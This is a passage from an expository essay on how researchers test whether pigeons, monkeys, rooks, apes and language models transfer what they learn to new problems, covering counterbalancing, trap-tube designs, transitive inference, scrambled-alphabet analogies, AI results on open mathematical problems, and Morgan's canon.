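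Bruner and colleagues had the same problem with rhesus monkeys they were training for radiation research. They gave 21 monkeys 40 two-choice problems, always in the same arrangement, and regularly left out the sample. The trials without it showed that 11 monkeys had memorised the answers and 10 were using the sample. Both groups had taken about equally long to learn, so the training scores alone would not have revealed the difference. Another monkey, trained on 200 four-choice problems, eventually got 98% right without the sample, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

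The solution was to counterbalance the problems. If the star is always correct when the choices are a star on the left and a moon on the right, a monkey can ignore the sample. Bruner and colleagues instead used each pair of pictures in all four possible ways, so that each picture was correct equally often and appeared equally often on each side. The monkey then had to look at the sample to know which picture to press. On problems like these, one monkey that had previously memorised its answers got close to 90% right with the sample and only between 50% and 60% without it. None of the 13 monkeys that had seen only counterbalanced problems learned to answer without the sample.

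All the monkeys that had memorised the first set switched to using the sample when they needed to. Both strategies had worked on the first set, so memorising it was not a sign that they couldn't match pictures.

When Bruner and colleagues counterbalanced only some of the problems, monkeys tended to memorise the others and use the sample only where they had to. An overall score can hide this mixture. A monkey that has memorised 14 of 40 two-choice problems and guesses the other 26 will get about 27 right, or 68%, which is significantly better than chance. The researchers therefore recommended looking at results for individual problems.

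Leaving out the sample shows whether an animal needs it, but not how the animal uses it. The counterbalanced set used 60 pairs in four ways, making 240 displays, and a monkey that can memorise 200 displays might also be able to memorise 240. If it had memorised what to do for each complete display, including the sample, it would do badly without the sample, as would a monkey that understood matching. Telling the two apart requires displays that the animal has never seen.

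### Three ways to learn the same task

In *Concept Learning and Learning Strategies* (1997), Anthony Wright trained pigeons to match with just three pictures, an apple, a duck and some grapes. Three pictures make 12 displays, because each of the three samples can appear with either of two wrong choices, and the right choice can be on either side. Wright trained each bird on six of the displays. He then tested it on the other six and on pictures it had never seen. A pigeon could have learned the task in at least three ways, and they predict different results:

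| What the pigeon learned | Other arrangements of the same pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| What to do for each whole display | Fails | Fails |
| A separate rule for each picture ("if duck, choose duck") | Passes | Fails |
| To choose whatever matches | Passes | Passes |

Wright also varied how often the birds had to peck the sample before the choices appeared. Birds that had to peck it once or not at all failed both tests, so they had memorised whole displays. Those that had to peck it 20 times passed both, and did as well with new pictures as with familiar ones. Each group had only four birds, but the difference between the groups was clear.

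Katz, Wright and Bodily (2007) recount in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* that, for about twenty years, researchers accepted that pigeons failed with new pictures because they had learned a separate rule for each picture. Testing only with new pictures could not have corrected this explanation, because pigeons fail that test whether they learn separate rules or memorise displays.

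The number of training pictures matters too. Kent Bodily and colleagues (2008) started pigeons on three pictures and doubled the set eight times, to 768, testing the birds with new pictures after each stage. *Temporal dynamics of task switching and abstract-concept learning in pigeons* (2015) reports that accuracy on the new pictures rose from chance to more than 80%, matching accuracy on the trained ones. A set of 768 pictures allows more than a million possible displays, so the birds could hardly have memorised them all.

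The birds were the same throughout, so by the end they had also had far more practice. Katz and Wright controlled for practice in a related experiment, in which pigeons judged whether two pictures were the same or different. Birds trained on a growing set of pictures did as well on new pictures as on old ones once the set reached 256. Control birds took the same tests at the same points in training but stayed on the original eight pictures, and they never did better than chance on new ones. This suggests that the improvement came from the variety of pictures rather than from practice. Monkeys needed only 128 pictures, so an experimenter who had stopped at 128 might have concluded that only monkeys have the concept of same and different.

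Katz and colleagues list three conditions for a transfer test. The new items must be unlike the old ones, the tester should use each only once, and the animal should do as well on them as on the items it trained with. Early pigeon studies did not meet the first condition. In one, birds trained with red and green did well with yellow and blue. But according to *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, pigeons see yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so the birds may have treated the new colours as the old ones.

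An animal can score well above chance on new items and still not meet the demand for equal performance. Katz and colleagues give the example of an animal that scores 90% on familiar items and 70% on new ones, where chance is 50%. They treat this result as inconclusive because the animal might be applying the concept half the time and guessing the rest, or it might have no concept and be relying on the new items' resemblance to familiar ones. They seem right that this doesn't establish the ability, but the lower score on new items isn't good evidence against it either. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* points out that pigeons tend to be wary of anything new, which could lower their accuracy even if they understood the task.

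### Number or something that goes with it

Testing an animal with new pictures won't expose a shortcut that works in all of them. Suppose a monkey has to choose the display with more dots, and all the dots are black and the same size. Four dots then contain twice as much black as two, so the monkey could succeed by choosing the display with more black, and it would keep succeeding on new displays drawn the same way.

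The tester could give both displays the same total area, say four square centimetres. Each dot is then one square centimetre in the four-dot display and two in the two-dot display, so the monkey can choose the display with smaller dots. If the tester mixes both kinds of display, a monkey might use a different shortcut for each kind, much as Bruner's monkeys memorised some problems and matched on others. Varying the size of the dots at random removes the link between size and number.

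Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace, the psychologist who had taught Nim to sign, went through this process with macaques in a 2000 study. According to *Position*, they ended up with seven sets of displays, each of which blocked some way of succeeding without using number. They also trained monkeys to touch displays of one to four items in ascending order, and found that the monkeys could then order pairs of displays with five to nine items without further training. A monkey that had only learned four categories of picture would have had no basis for doing this.

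Seven sets can rule out only the shortcuts that someone has thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Julian Reiss's view that support for a hypothesis depends on how many alternatives researchers have eliminated and how plausible those were. By that standard, the evidence that macaques used number is strong, because the eliminated alternatives include area and dot size, which are among the first things a monkey might use.

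### The trap-tube

The trap-tube is meant to show whether an animal can foresee what its own action will do. A piece of food lies inside a transparent horizontal tube, next to a pit, the trap, that hangs from the middle. The animal has a stick that fits into either end. It can get the food out by pushing it away from the trap, but if it pushes the food towards the trap, the food falls in and is lost.

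Suppose the food is just to the left of the trap. Pushing from the left sends it into the trap, so the animal has to put the stick in at the right-hand end, which is farther from the food. If the food is to the right of the trap, the left-hand end is both correct and farther away. An animal can therefore succeed every time by following the rule "push from the end farther from the food", even if it has never noticed the trap. Tebbich, Seed and colleagues (2007), in *Non tool-using rooks, Corvus frugilegus, solve the trap-tube problem*, mention rules of this kind, based on the distance to the food or the trap, as the alternative to understanding cause and effect.

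Seed, Hanus and Call (2011) recount in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* that only a minority of the capuchin monkeys and chimpanzees in the early studies learned the task, even after dozens of trials. To find out what the successful ones had learned, the experimenters turned the tube upside down. The trap now pointed upwards and could not catch anything, so an animal that understood it had no reason to prefer either end of the tube. The animals still avoided the trap, and the experimenters concluded that they had learned a rule about how the task looked.

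The problem with this control is that the trap is harmless. The animal gets the food whichever end it chooses, so it has no reason to give up a habit that has always worked. Völter and Call (2014), in *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, cite an experiment in which human adults, who presumably knew how a hole works, also tended to avoid the inverted trap and to insert the stick at the end farthest from the reward.

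Choosing at random when the tube was upside down would not have proved that an animal understood the trap either. An animal that had learned to avoid a pit below the tube, without knowing what pits do, would also choose at random, because an upside-down tube has no pit below it. *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task* (2006) reports that when apes could pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away, two orangutans and a chimpanzee avoided the trap only when it worked. That may be a sign of understanding, but a rule about avoiding pits below tubes would have produced the same behaviour.

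A better test would penalize the animal for following the wrong rule. *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (2006) describes one that Amanda Seed and her colleagues designed for rooks. The bird had to pull food along a tube towards one of two traps. Some traps had a black disc at the bottom, forming a pit that held the food. Others had the disc at the top, so the food could slide across it. A third kind had no disc, so the food fell through and the bird could eat it.

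| Design | The two traps | Other change | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disc at bottom, disc at top | None | Disc at top |
| B | Disc at bottom, no disc | None | No disc |
| C | Disc at top, no disc | Ends of tube blocked | No disc |
| D | Disc at top, no disc | Tube lowered onto the shelf | Disc at top |

Seven of the eight rooks learned design A or B in 30 to 140 trials, then solved the other design immediately. The rule "avoid the disc at the bottom" works for both designs, so it could explain this apparent transfer. Changing a task's appearance can't reveal whether an animal relies on a particular rule if that rule still works after the change.

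Designs C and D contain the same two traps, both of which had been safe before. In C, food that slides across the disc gets stuck in the blocked tube. In D, food that falls through is trapped under the tube, where the bird can't reach it. A rook that always prefers one of the traps gets one design completely right and the other completely wrong. Six of the seven rooks scored at chance on both designs, and one bird solved both.

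Luck is an unlikely explanation for that bird's result. She had 20 trials on each design. A bird that guesses will get 15 or more out of 20 right about 2% of the time, and will do so on both designs about once in 2,300 attempts. With seven birds tested, the probability that at least one would do this by guessing is around 0.3%. Still, one bird's result is weak evidence about rooks in general. The researchers called the result suggestive, and thought she might have worked out a more abstract rule instead of understanding the forces involved.

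Chimpanzees performed similarly. In *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool Use Is Removed* (2009), eight chimpanzees used their fingers to move food inside a box with equivalent traps. All eight learned the task, in 66 trials on average, and one passed the equivalents of both C and D. Of the 16 rooks and chimpanzees, 15 learned the original problem, but only two clearly passed both C and D or their equivalents.

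Seed and colleagues take a more generous view of the other chimpanzees because those that had learned the first box rapidly solved a new apparatus of a different size, shape, colour and material. All but one of a group without that experience failed to solve it in 150 trials. The experienced chimpanzees therefore weren't relying on a rule tied to the exact look of the first box. They could still have been using a rule like "avoid a pit with a floor", which would carry over to the new apparatus but not to designs C and D.

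Other results on transfer between trap tasks conflict. Three of six New Caledonian crows learned to solve a two-trap tube and could then solve a trap-table, a flat surface with a hole that food can fall into. But in *Tubes, tables and traps*, Martin-Ordas and Call (2008) report that great apes that solved both a tube and a table showed no sign of transferring anything they had learned from one to the other. Taylor (2020) interprets the crows' results as evidence that they understood the features they could see, such as the holes, but not gravity.

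### Keeping the cue and removing the cause

A transfer test normally keeps the principle and changes the appearance. Seed and colleagues also did the reverse. They gave six chimpanzees and six bonobos two strings with food tied to the far ends. One string had a gap in the middle, and eight of the 12 apes learned to pull the unbroken one. In another version, a lid hid the middle of both strings, and the experimenters stuck a broken and an unbroken piece of string on top of the lid, directly above the matching real strings. The apes could still see a gap that showed which string to avoid, but that gap was no longer the reason the food didn't come.

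None of the apes solved this version in 100 trials. If they had learned the first version just by associating a gap with failure, they should have been able to learn the second the same way. But the two gaps differed, and an ape may pay less attention to string on a lid than to string it can pull. Children gave a similar result with a trap box. All eight three-and-a-half-year-olds solved it when they could see the traps, but none did when the traps were covered and stickers on the cover marked their positions.

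These apes and children learned the real mechanism more easily than a cue with no causal connection to the food, contrary to the usual assumption that the shortcut is the easy way to solve a task.

### Why the first trial counts most

Transfer tests can also mislead because animals learn during them. Suppose a rook guesses for ten trials on a new design, then discovers which trap works and gets the next ten right. It will score about 15 out of 20, which is significantly better than chance, without having transferred anything. The first trial is the only one the animal faces without feedback from the new task.

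This worry may also apply to the successful rook. She would have had to learn two opposite responses in 20 trials each, whereas the rooks needed at least 30 trials to learn the original problem, so this seems unlikely but not impossible. Her first trials alone couldn't rule it out, because a bird that guesses has an even chance of getting any one trial right. First-trial evidence has to come from many animals, or from one animal on many new problems.

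*Task constraints mask great apes' ability to solve the trap-table task* (2008) reports that about 80% of apes got the food on the first trial when they had one tool and could choose where to insert it. If all 20 chimpanzees tested had been guessing, the chance of 16 or more succeeding would have been less than 1%.

The apes can't have learned this during the test, but they might have arrived with a habit of avoiding holes. Martin-Ordas and Call checked for such a habit in a different task in 2009. They hid food under one of two cups in the middle of a platform, then slid each cup outwards across a hole. Transparent plastic covered one hole and the other was open. Food under the cup that crossed the open hole would have fallen out, so it had to be under the other cup. Apes chose that cup more often than chance, even on the first trial. In the control condition, plastic covered both holes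 while the cups moved, and the experimenter uncovered one hole afterwards. The platform looked the same in both conditions when the apes chose, but in the control they no longer picked the cup with the food. If they had been avoiding cups beside open holes, they would have chosen the same way both times.

In 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow published a way to test one animal on many new problems. He gave rhesus monkeys hundreds of problems, each with two objects they hadn't seen before. Food was under the same object on every trial of a problem. A monkey could only guess on the first trial. If it understood this kind of problem, it would then choose the same object again if it had found food and switch if it hadn't, so it would be right from the second trial on. Early in the experiment, the monkeys needed many trials to learn each problem. After a few hundred problems, they were nearly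 always right on the second trial.

Harlow said that the monkeys had formed a learning set, or had learned how to learn. He measured how quickly they learned each new problem rather than how well they did on problems they had practised. Remembering the old objects didn't help, since every problem had new ones, and preferring a particular colour or shape didn't help either, since the food was as likely to be under one object as the other. But the monkeys may have learned only the rule "stay with the object if it had food, otherwise switch", which works for any pair of objects but is no use in a trap-tube.

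## Changed and new problems as tests of AI

Researchers can test transfer in language models as they do in pigeons and rooks, by changing a problem's surface details while keeping its principle. Performance dropped sharply in several such tests, mostly in models that developers have since replaced. In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous problems that no person had solved, which provided another source of unfamiliar problems.

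### An animal test for GPT-4o

If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Psychologists call this transitive inference, and Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, list pigeons, crows, rats and monkeys among the animals that seem to manage it. Sunayana Rane and colleagues adapted the animal test for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model, in *Position*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper.

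In the first experiment, each prompt linked seven items in a chain of six pairs and ended with a question about two of them. The items were animal names in order of real size, animal names in the reverse order, or strings of eight random characters. Some prompts used the words "bigger than" and others used the sign ">". None of these changes affects the logic, so a model that relies on the logic should do equally well on every version.

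The second experiment followed the form used with animals, which can't read a list of premises. GPT-4o received two unrelated words, chose one, and was told in the next message whether the choice was correct. The experiment again used seven words in a hidden order, and at first only neighbours appeared together. A was right when paired with B, B was right when paired with C, and so on up to F and G. Each pair appeared ten times, and GPT-4o learned it within three to five trials. GPT-4o then had to choose between words that had not been paired before, such as B and F.

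The version of the paper submitted for review gives these results:

| Problem | Help from the wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A against C, or B against D | Familiar order, and a word or sign for "bigger" | 100% |
| Animals in true order | Familiar order, and a word or sign | 97% |
| Random strings | A word or sign only | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order | A word or sign, but a misleading order | 78% |
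| Unrelated words with feedback | None | 40% |

GPT-4o's 40% is probably the result of guessing, which would average 50%. If each eligible pair came up once in each of the ten runs, GPT-4o got 24 out of 60 right, and random guessing would score that low or lower about 8% of the time.

*Position* is inconsistent about which pairs were eligible in the second experiment. It gives the distances tested as two to six places, but also states that the test words did not come from the ends of the series. Leaving out A and G makes sense, because A had always been right and G always wrong, and a model could get pairs containing them right just by remembering that. But without A and G, only six pairs are at least two places apart, and the longest distance is four places, between B and F. If the longer distances did occur, the failure is stranger, because any two words five or six places apart include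 an end word.

The end items matter more in the first experiment, which included them. The first item is never the smaller one in a pair, and the last is never the bigger one. A model that relied on this pattern and guessed on the other pairs would get 70% right on items two places apart, 75% on items three apart, 83% on items four apart, and 100% beyond that. Including the six pairs whose answers are in the prompt, it would average 86%. So the 92% for random strings is weaker evidence of inference than it looks.

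The same solver would also do better on items that are farther apart. Rane and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4o and compared it to the symbolic distance effect, in which people, pigeons and monkeys find distant items easier to compare than close ones. The resemblance may come entirely from the end items. Russin and colleagues noticed that some language models did better near the ends of a series, so they used series of 11 items and asked only about the middle seven. When the items were new and the models had no chance to reason first, 15 of the 22 models were less accurate on items six places apart than on neighbours, the opposite of Rane and colleagues' result.

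### Missing ability or unclear task

Rane and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o lacked a general ability for transitive inference. The feedback experiment is their strongest evidence, because the model had learned every pair it needed. But those pairs didn't guarantee that the words formed a ranking. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock doesn't beat paper. Geerts, Liu and colleagues make this point about their own experiments in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025). Training only on neighbouring pairs leaves the other pairs ambiguous, so a model's answers on those reflect its learning biases and not, strictly speaking, a capability.

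Unlike a pigeon, GPT-4o got an introductory message about how the trials worked and what ideal behaviour would be. Yet pigeons tend to treat the series as a ranking. One possible reason for the difference is that a pigeon's brain changes a little with every trial, whereas GPT-4o's parameters stayed fixed and the 60 training trials were just text in the conversation.

Geerts and colleagues compared these two ways of learning in small models that they trained from scratch on pictures of handwritten characters. When seven characters kept the same order throughout training, a model could store the order in its parameters. It then did better than chance on pairs it had never seen, however far apart the two characters were in the order. When the order changed each time and the model had to read it from the prompt, it learned to look up the pair in the prompt and copy the answer. It failed on pairs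 that weren't in the prompt, except those that included a character from either end of the order. But the same kind of model learned to infer the order of missing pairs from a prompt once its training included distant pairs.

Deliberate reasoning may not help with the animal version of the task. Russin and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which people took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs conscious memory, before learning a series from feedback. They did better on new pairs than people who had not taken it. Each group had only 11 people, but if the result is right, performance on the task depends partly on a kind of gradual learning that GPT-4o could not do during the test.

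The chance score is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o did not treat the words as a ranking unprompted, but poor evidence that it couldn't have. A simple control would be to repeat the experiment after telling the model that the words have a fixed order. In a related experiment by Geerts and colleagues, the premises were in the prompt and the models had to answer yes or no. Six of seven language models did better when told to imagine the items on a number line than on a circle, where "bigger" can lead back to the starting item. The difference was largest when the premises contradicted real sizes. Hints about a task's structure clearly matter, though this experiment compared a good hint with a bad one.

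The drop to 78% with reversed animals is also ambiguous, since a model that calls an elephant bigger than a mouse has said something true. Russin and colleagues tried to remove this ambiguity by telling models to use only the comparisons in the prompt. They tested 22 models on five kinds of real-world fact, such as animal weights and the populations of countries. Accuracy was still higher with true orders than with reversed ones in 81 of the 110 combinations of model and fact type, so unclear instructions don't explain all of the difference.

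People also do worse when the premises are false, so such a drop doesn't distinguish a model from a person. In another experiment by the same researchers, 50 people read statements that put nine animals in a scrambled order of weight, and had to answer according to the statements. For animals two or more places apart, they got 83 to 87% right when the correct answer was true in reality and 56 to 61% when it was false. The statements came in random order, which made the task harder than GPT-4o's, so the scores aren't comparable.

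Letting the models reason before answering restored much of the lost accuracy. When they could use up to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) to reason, accuracy on reversed orders rose by at least ten percentage points in 89 of the 110 combinations. With new items, most models needed more reasoning for items farther apart, as expected if they were going through the premises one at a time. GPT-4o was not trained to reason at length before answering, so its results are a poor guide to models that were.

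Even the 2026 study used only models with public parameters, 70 billion at most. It put the premises in the prompt, updating Rane and colleagues' first experiment but not their second. Nobody seems to have published the feedback version with a current leading model. *CheeseBench* (2026) takes a similar approach with nine tasks from rodent experiments. Its instructions don't mention a goal, so a model has to discover from rewards what to do. A low score on such a test could again mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it hasn't worked out what the tester wants.

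### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave problems like this to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem. It also did well on number puzzles, word analogies and stories, and the psychologists concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in it without direct training.

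The alphabet is one of the most common sequences in text, so GPT-3 might have been continuing a familiar string. Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested this in *Response* (2023) by giving GPT-3 and GPT-4 a reordered alphabet along with each problem. They also included some problems that involved skipping a letter. Both models did worse than they had with the usual alphabet.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger version with 263 people and three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They moved two, five, ten or twenty letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. If *b* and *u* swap places, for example, *a u c d* is in the right order and the next letter is *e*. On simple problems, people did about as well with the new alphabets as with the old one, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. On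 complicated problems, both people and models did badly with every alphabet, so the change made less difference.

People's scores did not fall, so the models' drop can't be explained by the new problems simply being harder. Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets by asking which letter came before or after another, and the models were usually right.

Changes to the other problems had mixed effects. The number puzzles are grids with a missing entry, normally at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap elsewhere, people did as well as before but the models did much worse. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on either people or the models. If the models had only been recalling familiar sequences of digits, the symbols should have made them do worse. In the story problems, the order of the possible answers affected the models'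 choices but not people's.

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), a reply by the original researchers, argues that a scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. A solver has to work out where each letter stands in an unfamiliar list, and language models of the time were bad at counting. The researchers gave the scrambled problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the letters' positions, without being told to, and did about as well as people. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than people.

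This is a good reply because it addresses a specific obstacle by removing it. But Webb and colleagues told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. Testing a third version that could write out its reasoning but not use code would have separated the two effects. Trouble with counting also seems a less natural explanation for failures on the simplest problems, where the solver only has to find a letter in the list and read the one after it. The models could usually do this when Lewis and Mitchell asked them directly.

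Another possible explanation for errors on scrambled-alphabet problems is that a model might find the rule but still give a more familiar string. Mitchell's lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, describes research in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was an unusual piece of text than when it was a common one, even when the tasks were otherwise equivalent. In a scrambled alphabet, nearly every right answer is unusual text.

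Some errors were also less bad than they looked, because they followed a valid but simpler rule. Webb and colleagues found that this was true of 46% of GPT-4's wrong answers, compared with 39% of people's in Lewis and Mitchell's data. The dispute established that these models' skill at analogy depended on familiar material much more than people's did, but not that the models had no general skill. None of them was a reasoning model, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left those for later work.

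### Right answers with an unintended rule

Changing a problem can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the new version. The ConceptARC study looked for shortcuts more directly, by asking solvers to explain their answers. In ARC puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set of these puzzles, each based on one basic idea, such as inside and outside, or horizontal and vertical.

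Mitchell's group used these puzzles for the comparison described at the start. o3 and two other reasoning models stated the intended rule for about 70% of their correct grids, and people did so for about 90% of theirs. In the remaining cases, the models stated a rule that either didn't fit the examples or fit them but missed the idea behind the puzzle.

*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities* gives an example of a puzzle whose intended rule was about horizontal and vertical shapes. o3 ignored orientation and stated a rule that was wrong for the examples but happened to produce the right grid. The models received each grid as text, with numbers standing for colours, such as 1 for blue and 2 for red. Google's Gemini found a pattern in these numbers that fitted the examples, but it got the new grid wrong. A person looking at the colours could not have found that pattern, so by presenting the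 grids as text, the testers had created a shortcut that only the models could use.

The rule a model gives may not be the one it used. Mitchell's group found that the rules nearly always matched the grids the models produced, even when the grids were wrong, which makes it more likely that the models used those rules. A transfer test could provide stronger evidence. Testers could shuffle the numbers that stand for the colours and give the same puzzle again. A rule about shapes would still produce the same picture, while a rule about the numbers would usually produce a different one. The last two rook designs use the same logic.

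A rule that fits every example is not a mistake in reasoning, even if the puzzle's designer intended a different one. But the 70% figure does show that a benchmark score can overstate how often a model has grasped the intended idea. A program that has the idea of "horizontal" should be able to use it outside grids, where a rule about colour codes doesn't work.

The original ARC puzzles no longer separate people from the best AI. In 2024 the contest's organisers offered $600,000 for a program that could solve 84% of a private set within strict limits on computing. Nobody won the prize, but the early version of o3 mentioned above soon passed that mark on a similar set, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. In the August 2026 version of the Epoch index, the best models were probably ahead of the average person and behind experts on abstract puzzles more broadly. That is a large change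 from the models in the alphabet dispute. These results don't show how often today's models use the intended rule to reach their answers, and the 70% figure is for models from 2025.

### Problems nobody had solved

Testers have to work hard to make sure an answer isn't in the training data. They don't have to do this for unsolved problems or forecasts, because no answer exists yet. Three results from 2026 are particularly useful evidence.

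In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026). By July the Anthropic model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. The counterexample shows that the claim is false in three or more dimensions. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, after about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds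 under a smooth outside force.

These results show that language models can do more than repeat answers they have read. The results are also hard to explain as filling in gaps between very similar problems, since mathematicians who knew the existing work had been stuck for decades. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao judged that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find this counterexample, even though checking it is extremely quick and a fast computer can try a great many candidates.

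A promising approach to an unsolved problem can leak, even though there is no known answer to leak. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method for Navier–Stokes after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. As with Clever Hans, the question is how much the performance depended on cues from people. If Buckmaster is right, the agents deserve less credit for the idea, though they still had to turn it into a complete proof.

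How much flexibility the results show depends on what one compares them with. An open conjecture is a new problem but a very familiar kind of problem for models, because they learn from an enormous amount of mathematics and developers can train them on it with automatic checking. It is also a familiar kind of problem for a mathematician who solves it, and nobody would call the mathematician inflexible. The test of flexibility proposed for animals, however, was whether they can carry a solution from one domain to another. A proof could pass that test if it used methods from a distant field, which one would have to check by reading the proof.

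The evidence for breadth is weaker. The three problems come from different parts of mathematics, which suggests breadth within the subject. They provide no evidence about tasks that a proof checker can't check, such as cooking, negotiating a contract or calming a frightened child. They also provide little evidence about whether the same systems fail at simple problems, which would lower their generality by the measure described earlier.

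Reported successes on open problems don't give a success rate, because newspapers cover the problems AI systems solve, while most failed attempts go unpublished. Solving three out of five famous problems is more impressive than solving three out of five thousand, although both are remarkable. Researchers could measure the rate by publishing a list of open problems in advance, limiting time and computing, and reporting every result.

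The test is also unusual because its subject was a system of ten thousand agents. They worked for 88 hours, which adds up to 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent. The whole system can clearly solve the problem, but the result does not show whether one copy of the model could solve it in a day, which someone deciding whether to rely on a single agent would need to know.

### What counts as new

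When Anthony Wright tested pigeons on new pictures, he knew which pictures they had trained on. Nobody can make a comparable list for a leading language model, because its training text is too large for anyone to read and developers rarely publish it. A tester would also need to know whether the text contains anything similar enough to a test problem to help the model solve it, which depends on how the model uses its training. A tester can therefore guess that a scrambled alphabet is unusual, but can't measure how unusual it is for a particular model.

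Small models avoid the problem, because researchers can control everything they are trained on. Russin and colleagues trained networks on 100 different orderings of the same items. When a few orderings made up most of the training, the networks memorised them and did badly on new ones. With more varied training, they got better at working out a new ordering from the prompt and worse at remembering the old ones. Over a fairly wide range in between, they did well at both. Pigeons trained on a growing set of pictures showed a very similar pattern. The result supports the idea that varied training produces transfer, but it doesn't show how varied the training of Claude or Gemini was in any particular respect.

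A changed problem also becomes a less reliable test once it is public, because later models may have learned from it. Lewis and Mitchell put their problems and results online, so if a 2026 model solved every problem, that would be weak evidence that it had overcome the shortcoming they found. A failure would be more informative, because the model would have failed despite a possible advantage.

Making new problems for each test helps only partly. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to arrange 26 letters, so no model can have practised on all of them. But a developer can train a model on a few million scrambled alphabets, and it may then handle any other. This would be a real skill, but like the learning sets of Harlow's monkeys, it would work in only one kind of task. To find out whether the model had become better at analogies, a tester would have to invent another kind of change, and once that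 was published, developers could train models on it too.

The first trial is the most informative one for animals, but it is also a problem in tests of AI models. Models are easier to test than animals in one respect. If a tester starts a new conversation for each problem and the model keeps no memory between conversations, it learns nothing from one problem to the next, so every problem is a first trial.

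But a model may have had thousands of trials before the test if its developers included problems of this type in its training. A reasoning model can also try several approaches before it writes its answer, and an agent with a computer can run its code, see it fail and try again. The first answer a tester receives may therefore follow dozens of attempts. With an agent, the tester can at least record every attempt and every check, and count separately the problems the agent solved before receiving any feedback.

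## Choosing between a simple and a rich explanation

One rook solved every version of the trap-tube task, but she could have done it either by understanding what stops the food or by working out an abstract rule about discs and tubes. Experimenters can rule out particular rules, but they are often left with two explanations that fit the results. Many comparative psychologists then prefer the less impressive one, citing Morgan's canon, a principle from the 1890s.

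### What Morgan meant

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a dog that could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat what worked, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's 2026 entry on Morgan's canon. Someone who saw only the finished trick might have thought that the dog understood latches.

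Morgan, in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), made this kind of caution a rule. He held that psychologists should not attribute an animal's behaviour to "the exercise of a higher psychical faculty" if one that "stands lower in the psychological scale" could have produced it. In the dog's case, the higher faculty would be reasoning about the latch, and the lower one learning by trial and error.

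In the chapter containing his canon, Morgan warned against choosing an explanation because it is the simplest, though many later writers took the canon as advice to do so. He wrote that an explanation's simplicity is "no necessary criterion of its truth". A sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler explanation of the Colorado's canyon than ages of erosion, but it would be wrong. He thought crediting an animal with reason was often the simple explanation, because that is how we explain one another's behaviour. He later added that the canon doesn't rule out a higher process if there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

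Morgan also thought we can interpret other minds only by comparison with our own. He imagined a chronometer trying to work out how other timepieces run without opening them. It would assume they all had a mainspring like its own, and would never think of weights and a pendulum.

### Three arguments for the canon

The argument from parsimony has two premises:

- If two explanations fit the evidence equally well, the simpler one is more likely to be true.
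- An explanation that uses only lower processes is simpler.

Morgan denied the first. The second depends on what one counts, as the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick points out in *Against Morgan's Canon*. If people and chimpanzees behave alike, a single mechanism inherited from their common ancestor requires fewer evolutionary changes than two separate mechanisms. An explanation by simple learning may also need many assumptions about the animal's past experience.

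In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, the philosopher Elliott Sober objects that Morgan's canon ranks kinds of cause, which has nothing to do with statistical simplicity. A statistical model is more complex when it has more adjustable parameters, the quantities researchers estimate from data. A model in which only smoking causes lung cancer is exactly as simple as one in which only asbestos does. An explanation with one higher process can therefore be simpler than an explanation with several lower ones.

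A similar argument is valid but proves less. An animal that has both a lower and a higher faculty has the lower one, so "it has the lower faculty" is at least as probable as "it has both". But that is no reason to think it has only the lower one, just as knowing that a basket contains at least one apple is no reason to think it contains exactly one. In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, Sober (2018) defends a "razor of silence", which leaves the higher faculty undecided when there is no evidence for it, but not a "razor of denial", which rejects it.

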